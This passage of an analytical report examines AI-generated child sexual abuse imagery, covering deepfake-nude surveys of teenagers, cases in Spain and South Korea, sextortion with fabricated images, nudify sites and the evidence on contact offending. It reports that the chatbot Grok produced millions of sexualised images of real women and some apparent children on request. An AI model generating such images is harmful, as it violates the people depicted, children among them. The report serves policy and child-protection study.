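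The best-documented flood of useless AI-related reports so far came from a company's filter rather than from offenders. A Senate report found that some technology companies had sent investigators so many innocuous images that they distracted them from valid cases (Washington Times, 2026). Police probably spent less time on Amazon's million reports than one might expect, because the reports contained nothing to act on. NCMEC also sorts reports by urgency, and in 2025 it passed on more than 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. This sorting protects children whose reports contain clear signs of danger. It does less for a child who appears only in an unexplained image, the kind of case that synthetic images make harder.

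### Defendants who call real evidence fake

A man on trial for abusing a child might also claim that a recording of the abuse is synthetic, which lawyers call the deepfake defence. It can work even when the recording is genuine, because jurors who know that convincing fakes exist may doubt it. Researchers call the advantage liars gain from this doubt the "liar's dividend".

Even in countries that ban synthetic images, the claim could matter in a trial for the abuse itself, because the recording is evidence that the abuse took place. Prosecutors can often rebut the claim with the original file, the recording device, details of the room or the child's account. The claim is hardest to rebut when the child is too young to testify and only a copy of the recording survives.

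The Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are currently limited in cases involving AI CSAM, although courts already face disputes over other synthetic media. The effect on deterrence is probably small for now. If courts would otherwise convict 60 of every 100 defendants in such trials, and the defence succeeded for three of those 60, expected punishment would fall by 5%. Abusers who overestimated their chances of using the defence successfully would be deterred less than this figure implies.

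### The claim that AI CSAM raises the risk of contact offending

The foundation makes its claim about contact offending with varying confidence. In the summary of its 2026 report, it states that AI CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending". In the body of the report, it says that using realistic synthetic material "may increase the risk of escalation", and on its web page it says that such imagery "can increase" the risk of progression to contact abuse. The more cautious versions require only that the images have this effect on some people, while the summary implies that they raise the risk overall.

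Its main evidence is the Finnish surveys, which cannot show whether respondents had approached children before they first viewed CSAM. In one survey, 10% of respondents had sought contact online at least weekly. The foundation concludes that this survey "demonstrates a clear link between CSAM consumption, desensitisation, and lower inhibition", but the answers it cites do not measure desensitisation or inhibition.

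The foundation's other sources do not fill this gap. The foundation cites a 2013 book chapter on the trade in CSAM for the claim that any such material reinforces sexual interest in children, but the chapter appeared a decade before the first reports of AI CSAM. It cites Ó Ciardha and colleagues for the claim that synthetic material does so too, but they argue mostly from theory and from research on other material. Rackham goes further, stating that AI CSAM is "proven" to be more likely to increase addiction to such content, but cites no study.

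Hotline analysts assess files and rarely learn who looked at them, so they are in a poor position to test a claim about what viewers do later. They are much better able to recognise known victims in new images, and that part of the foundation's case is strong. The evidence it cites on contact offending supports a warning that some users of AI CSAM may be dangerous to children, and police have good reason to check whether a suspect has access to a child. But that evidence does not establish that the images made those users more dangerous, or that AI CSAM has raised the number of contact offences.

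## New offenders: pupils, acquaintances and extortionists

The dispute over substitution mostly concerns adults who are already sexually attracted to children. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a fraudster who threatens a child with one, may have no such attraction. Offenders without it were unlikely to view real CSAM or commit a contact offence anyway, so the fake image does not replace either. It might still replace something else, such as ordinary bullying or another kind of fraud.

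### Motives that soon fade

Delay gives an angry or curious person time to lose interest. In a hypothetical example, humiliating a girl is worth 8 units to a boy on the day they quarrel, and half as much each day after that. If a convincing fake would take him three days and 3 units of effort, it would be worth only 1 unit by the time he finished, so he is unlikely to start. If it takes a minute and 1 unit of effort, he makes it while he is still angry, and he may have sent it to his friends before his anger fades.

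Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that many adolescents have sexual fantasies about their peers, which harm nobody while they stay private, but that AI tools let them turn a fantasy into a picture that others can see and pass on.

Few researchers have asked the makers about their motives. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection organisation Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Only 24 said they had made a deepfake nude, a realistic fake nude image of a real person. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge for bullying, a 15-year-old boy was curious and an 18-year-old woman had been dared. Others mentioned sexual arousal. About 71% had learned of the tools through social media, where some may have come across them without looking. Roughly a third had depicted a minor, and most an adult.

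Percentages based on 24 people are very rough. Still, none of these motives requires a lasting sexual interest in children, and a 14-year-old attracted to another 14-year-old does not have one in the clinical sense.

Adults also target people they know. In a 2020 poll reported by the security company Sensity, 63% of users of an early image-altering service said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. When an adult targets a child he knows, as Hugh Nelson's customers did, sexual interest is a more likely explanation than a passing grudge. People who target acquaintances therefore include both new offenders and people who were already dangerous.

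### How many teenagers make these images

The best-known figure on pupils comes from a 2023 Thorn survey of 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17, published in 2024. Of those surveyed, 11% thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nude images of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) concluded that as many as one in five knew of such a case, but that figure counts every refusal to answer as a yes.

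Even a figure of 11% is weak evidence of how many pupils make the images, because many pupils can know about the same maker. In a school of 1,000, ten makers would be enough to produce that figure if a different 11 pupils knew about each one. Asking teenagers directly whether they have made such images gives lower figures. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports the latest, from November 2025. They are very different from those of Steel, who surveyed American teenagers in January 2025.

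| Survey of 13- to 17-year-olds | Number asked | Had made an image | Said someone had made one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 | 1% (of someone else) | 6% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 | 55% (of themselves) | 36% (without consent) |
| Thorn, November 2025 | 657 | 2% (of someone else) | 4% |

The two surveys asked different questions about making images, which explains part of the gap in that column but not why six to nine times as many of Steel's respondents said they were victims. Steel showed the consent form and questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 agreed, so the families who took part may have been unusual. More than a quarter of the participants who went on to the survey gave an age outside the range, which raises doubts about who was answering.

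Careless answers could also have inflated Steel's figures, because four of the five possible answers to each question counted as yes. But about two in five respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the 36%, if the rest had answered as Thorn's respondents did in 2024. Steel used several checks to remove careless respondents, so random answers are unlikely to explain the whole figure.

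Thorn's figures are probably closer to the truth. In Steel's survey, 44% of teenagers had shared an AI-made nude of themselves, but only 11% of those in Thorn's latest survey had ever shared a nude picture of themselves. Sharing AI-made nudes is unlikely to be four times as common as sharing real ones. Thorn's figures may still be too low, because teenagers may not admit to making such images and victims do not always find out about them.

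A rate of 2% would still mean roughly 400,000 American teenagers. But this estimate comes from about 13 respondents, and six joking answers would account for about half of it. The fall in reported victims from 6% to 4% could easily be due to chance. But the two Thorn surveys do suggest that the practice did not surge among American teenagers between late 2024 and late 2025, although the tools kept improving.

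Boys are victims too. In Thorn's latest survey, 5% of teenage boys and 2% of teenage girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation found that girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI images it assessed in 2025. The gap between boys and girls in the survey may be chance, but the two sources also cover different images. The foundation's analysts see images that circulate online, while a boy threatened by an extortionist may know of one that was never sent to anyone else.

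In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84% of young people said these images cause harm, while 9% said they do not, most often giving the reason that the images are fake. About 20% of the teenagers thought it was legal for a minor to make such an image of another minor. Correcting that mistake might deter some of them, but it would not stop someone who makes an image because it will hurt a classmate.

### Pupils in Spain and South Korea

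In September 2023, more than 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in and around the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had turned ordinary photographs of them into fake nudes and shared them by phone. The service the boys used reportedly charged €10 for 25 images, which many schoolchildren could afford. In 2024 a youth court put 15 minors on probation for a year for creating child abuse images and for offences against the girls' moral integrity. Police also looked into an attempt to extort money from one girl with a fake picture.

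South Korea's crisis was much larger. The Korea Herald reports that police began a crackdown after the August 2024 discovery of chat rooms where members shared AI-made sexual images of people they knew. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* reports that police arrested 573 suspects for deepfake sex crimes between January and November that year. Of these, 463 (81%) were teenagers or younger, including 94 children aged 10 to 13, who are exempt from criminal liability.

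That percentage covers only the people police caught. Teenagers who share pictures with classmates are easy to identify, but an adult who keeps them to himself may never attract attention. Some of the victims were adults. The Star's *Police* (2024) puts the teenage share of victims in cases from 2021 to 2023 at about 60%. One 15-year-old arrested after that period had made 590 videos of female celebrities.

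The teenage share of suspects was down to 62% in the year to October 2025, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). The number of teenagers did not fall, since police made 1,438 arrests in the broader category they now use, which would include roughly 890 teenagers. Part of the increase in arrests must come from a change in the law in October 2024, which made it a crime to possess or view such material and removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute it.

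Publicity also affected the number of reports. Police received 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown and 17.57 a day in one week of September 2024. The rate had fallen to 2.86 by late October (The Korea Times, 2024). Many victims probably came forward about older images once the story broke, so the rise exaggerates how quickly offending grew, and the fall is poor evidence that the crackdown stopped it. A victim support centre, whose figures do not depend on police priorities, recorded 423 reports of manipulated images in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024 (South China Morning Post, *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI*), although publicity would have affected these figures too.

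Many pupils did not regard the images as serious. In an education ministry survey of 2,145 pupils, 62% of middle school pupils and 48% of high school pupils said people made deepfakes as a prank (Yoon, 2025, *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*). A Seoul police officer likewise said that many young suspects had treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends (The Korea Times, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). Unlike suspects talking to the police, the surveyed pupils had no obvious reason to give this explanation.

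When pupils make these images for their friends, the friends' approval is part of the reward. Laughter from the group encourages more pictures, and each pupil who passes one on commits an offence that takes even less effort than making it. This normalises the behaviour without any growing sexual interest in children, unlike the process researchers usually have in mind when they study CSAM users.

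### Extortion without a real image

An extortionist who wanted to threaten a child with a sexual image used to need a real one, and usually got it by posing as someone the child would like and persuading the child to send it. Most attempts failed at that stage. An offender can now fabricate an image from any ordinary photograph and begin with the threat.

A hypothetical offender contacts 1,000 children. If he needs a real picture to threaten them, 20 send one and five of those give in to his demands. With fabricated pictures he can threaten all 1,000. The threat is weaker because the child knows the image is false, but if 1% give in, he has ten victims instead of five. Fabricated pictures give him more victims as long as more than 0.5% of the children give in.

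AI fabrication also increases the number of children at risk. Only 9% of the minors in Thorn's latest survey had shared a nude picture of themselves. Another 13% had considered it but decided not to, mainly for fear of a leak. That caution protects a child from extortion with real pictures but not with fabricated ones. If extortionists could previously threaten only the 9%, fabrication would multiply the number of possible targets by about 11. The true increase is smaller, because offenders could always trick more children into sending pictures.

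Financial extortionists differ most from the offenders in the substitution debate. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research describing some of them as people who run several kinds of online fraud. These offenders have no sexual urge that a synthetic image could relieve. They compare the income from threatening children with that from other frauds, and cheaper images make the threats more profitable.

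The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study by Thorn and NCMEC of financial sexual extortion reports from 2020 to 2023. Among reports with enough detail to identify the tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. Much of the data predates today's tools. The other 89% did not involve such threats, which suggests that offenders were already extorting large numbers of children without fabricating images.

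Later data do not show a general rise in extortion. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 4% of minors said someone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, compared with 6% in 2023. The later question used a slightly narrower definition of a sexual image, which may explain some of the fall. It also did not separate real images from fake ones, so threats using fake images could have become more common even as the total fell.

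Sometimes an offender can coerce victims just by claiming that fakes of them exist. South Korean police arrested four teenagers who had falsely told victims on social media that fake videos of them were circulating, then used that lie to pressure them into making real ones. The Star reports that the four produced 79 illegal recordings in ten months. The claim was believable because people knew such fakes were easy to make.

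In cases like this one, more real material is produced as fakes become easier to make, which is the opposite of what substitution predicts. In Thorn's 2025 survey, extortionists most often demanded additional sexual images, which 36% of victims reported, compared with 16% who reported demands for money. Fewer than 50 respondents had been extorted, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

### What happened when the cost changed

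Commercial services that make sexual images of real people have become cheap as well as easy to use. The full version of an early program cost $50 in 2019, and four years later images in the Spanish case cost 40 cents each. If use responds to price, it should have grown considerably.

Web traffic figures show that demand for "nudify" sites is large, but not whether it is rising or falling. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024, counted 200 million visits in the first half of that year. In 2025 the publication Indicator estimated that 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. These figures cover different sites, one counts visits while the others count visitors, and all leave out people who moved to phone apps or general-purpose AI.

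Indicator calculated that the sites might earn up to $36 million a year. With 18.5 million visitors a month, that is at most about 16 cents per visitor per month, so most visitors probably paid nothing. Many may have left without using the sites, and the counts don't show how many visitors were minors or intended to use a minor's photograph. But a service that earns so little per visitor needs a very large number of visitors, which gives its operator a reason to advertise to people who were not looking for it.

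Grok provides a clearer test, because both the increase in access and the later restriction were sudden. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on his social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children to show them in revealing clothing or undressed. The requests were free, and the results appeared in the same conversation.

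*The New York Times* counted about 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from December 31, around 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. The group projected the figure for children from roughly 100 images in the sample. It counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the 23,000 would not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

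The surge came from publicity and imitation as well as low cost. Musk publicised the feature on December 31 by posting an altered picture of himself in a bikini, and users could see from every public result what they could ask for. The surge is good evidence that many people will make sexualised images of others when doing so is free, visible and apparently accepted, but we can't tell from it how many would have done so if only the price had changed.

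On January 8 and 9, X limited image requests to paying subscribers, and the number of images dropped considerably. About a week later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A subscription costs money and requires payment details, which make a user easier to trace. Either the cost or the risk of being traced could have deterred people, though public interest might have faded anyway. The count also covered only Grok's public account, and reporters found that its separate app still produced some such images. Nobody has measured how many of the users on X stopped and how many continued elsewhere.

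Thorn finished its latest survey on December 1, four weeks before the surge, so its 2% does not include any teenagers who first made such an image with Grok.

### Whether the images replace older abuse

A pupil who makes a fake nude might otherwise have spread a rumour or passed on a real picture. In Thorn's surveys, the share of minors who admitted resharing someone else's nude image without consent fell from 10% in 2024 to 3% in 2025. Pupils switching to deepfakes cannot account for a fall that large, because only 2% of teenagers had made a deepfake nude, hardly more than the year before. Reports of online bullying also fell by seven points, so something broader had probably changed, either in young people's behaviour or in who took the survey.

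Yoon gives South Korean police figures for teenagers accused of several kinds of sex crime. Subtracting the deepfake cases from the wider totals gives the figures below.

| Offences by South Korean teenagers | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 52 | 548 | Up more than tenfold |
| Secret filming and other image offences | 988 | 824 | −17% |
| All other sex crimes | 3,538 | 2,888 | −18% |
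| Total | 4,578 | 4,260 | −7% |

Secret filming fell at about the same rate as other sex crimes. It should have fallen faster if deepfakes had mainly replaced it, which suggests that most of the deepfakes were additional. The calculation assumes that the deepfake figures count only teenagers, as Yoon's comparison with 2025 implies. If a fifth of those cases involved adults, the fall in filming would be only about 6%, and the case for replacement would be even weaker. Police attention could have distorted any of these numbers, particularly in 2024.

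American evidence also suggests that old and new forms of abuse occur together. In 2024 a national sexual-assault hotline told reporters that more children were contacting it about both fake nudes and the sharing of real ones. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 34% of all teenagers reported an "online sexual interaction", such as a request for nude pictures, compared with 67% of those who had made or shared deepfake nudes or had been extorted (Thorn). This second group includes both offenders and victims, so the overlap does not show that the same pupils commit both kinds of abuse, but it does suggest that the new abuse often affects teenagers who already face other harms.

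Replacement is more plausible for extortion. An offender has limited time, so he may fabricate images instead of slowly trying to win a child's trust. If total extortion really fell between 2023 and 2025, some fabricated threats may have replaced older ones. A child who never sent a picture may also find it easier to tell a parent, because there is less to feel ashamed of. But fabrication also lets the same offender reach far more children, so the number of victims could rise even if he abandons the old method entirely.

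### Links to later contact offences

No study has followed pupils who made these images to see whether they later committed contact offences. Research on other young offenders gives some reason to expect that few will. In a 2016 review of more than 33,000 young people who had committed sexual offences, the psychologist Michael Caldwell found that about 5% were caught for another sexual offence. In studies from 2000 onwards, the figure was below 3%. Most of these young people had committed more serious offences than making a fake picture, although being caught may have changed their later behaviour.

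The South Korean totals are consistent with this. Teenagers' sex crimes other than image offences fell while deepfakes multiplied, so any effect on contact offences was too small to reverse the trend within two years. A slower effect would not show up yet. The Korea Times' *Digital sex crimes by intimate partners increase, report finds* (2026) also describes a decline in several forms of sexual violence, but the survey behind it covered adults' experiences over their whole lives, so it is a poor measure of recent changes among pupils.

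Extortion is more directly connected to contact offences, because an offender can use the threat to demand a meeting. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 16% of victims, only about six or seven children, said the person threatening them had wanted to meet. Some of the images were probably real, and the survey did not cover whether a meeting took place. Even so, such an offender may already intend to abuse the child, and a fabricated image gives him a way to reach the child that AI does not otherwise provide.
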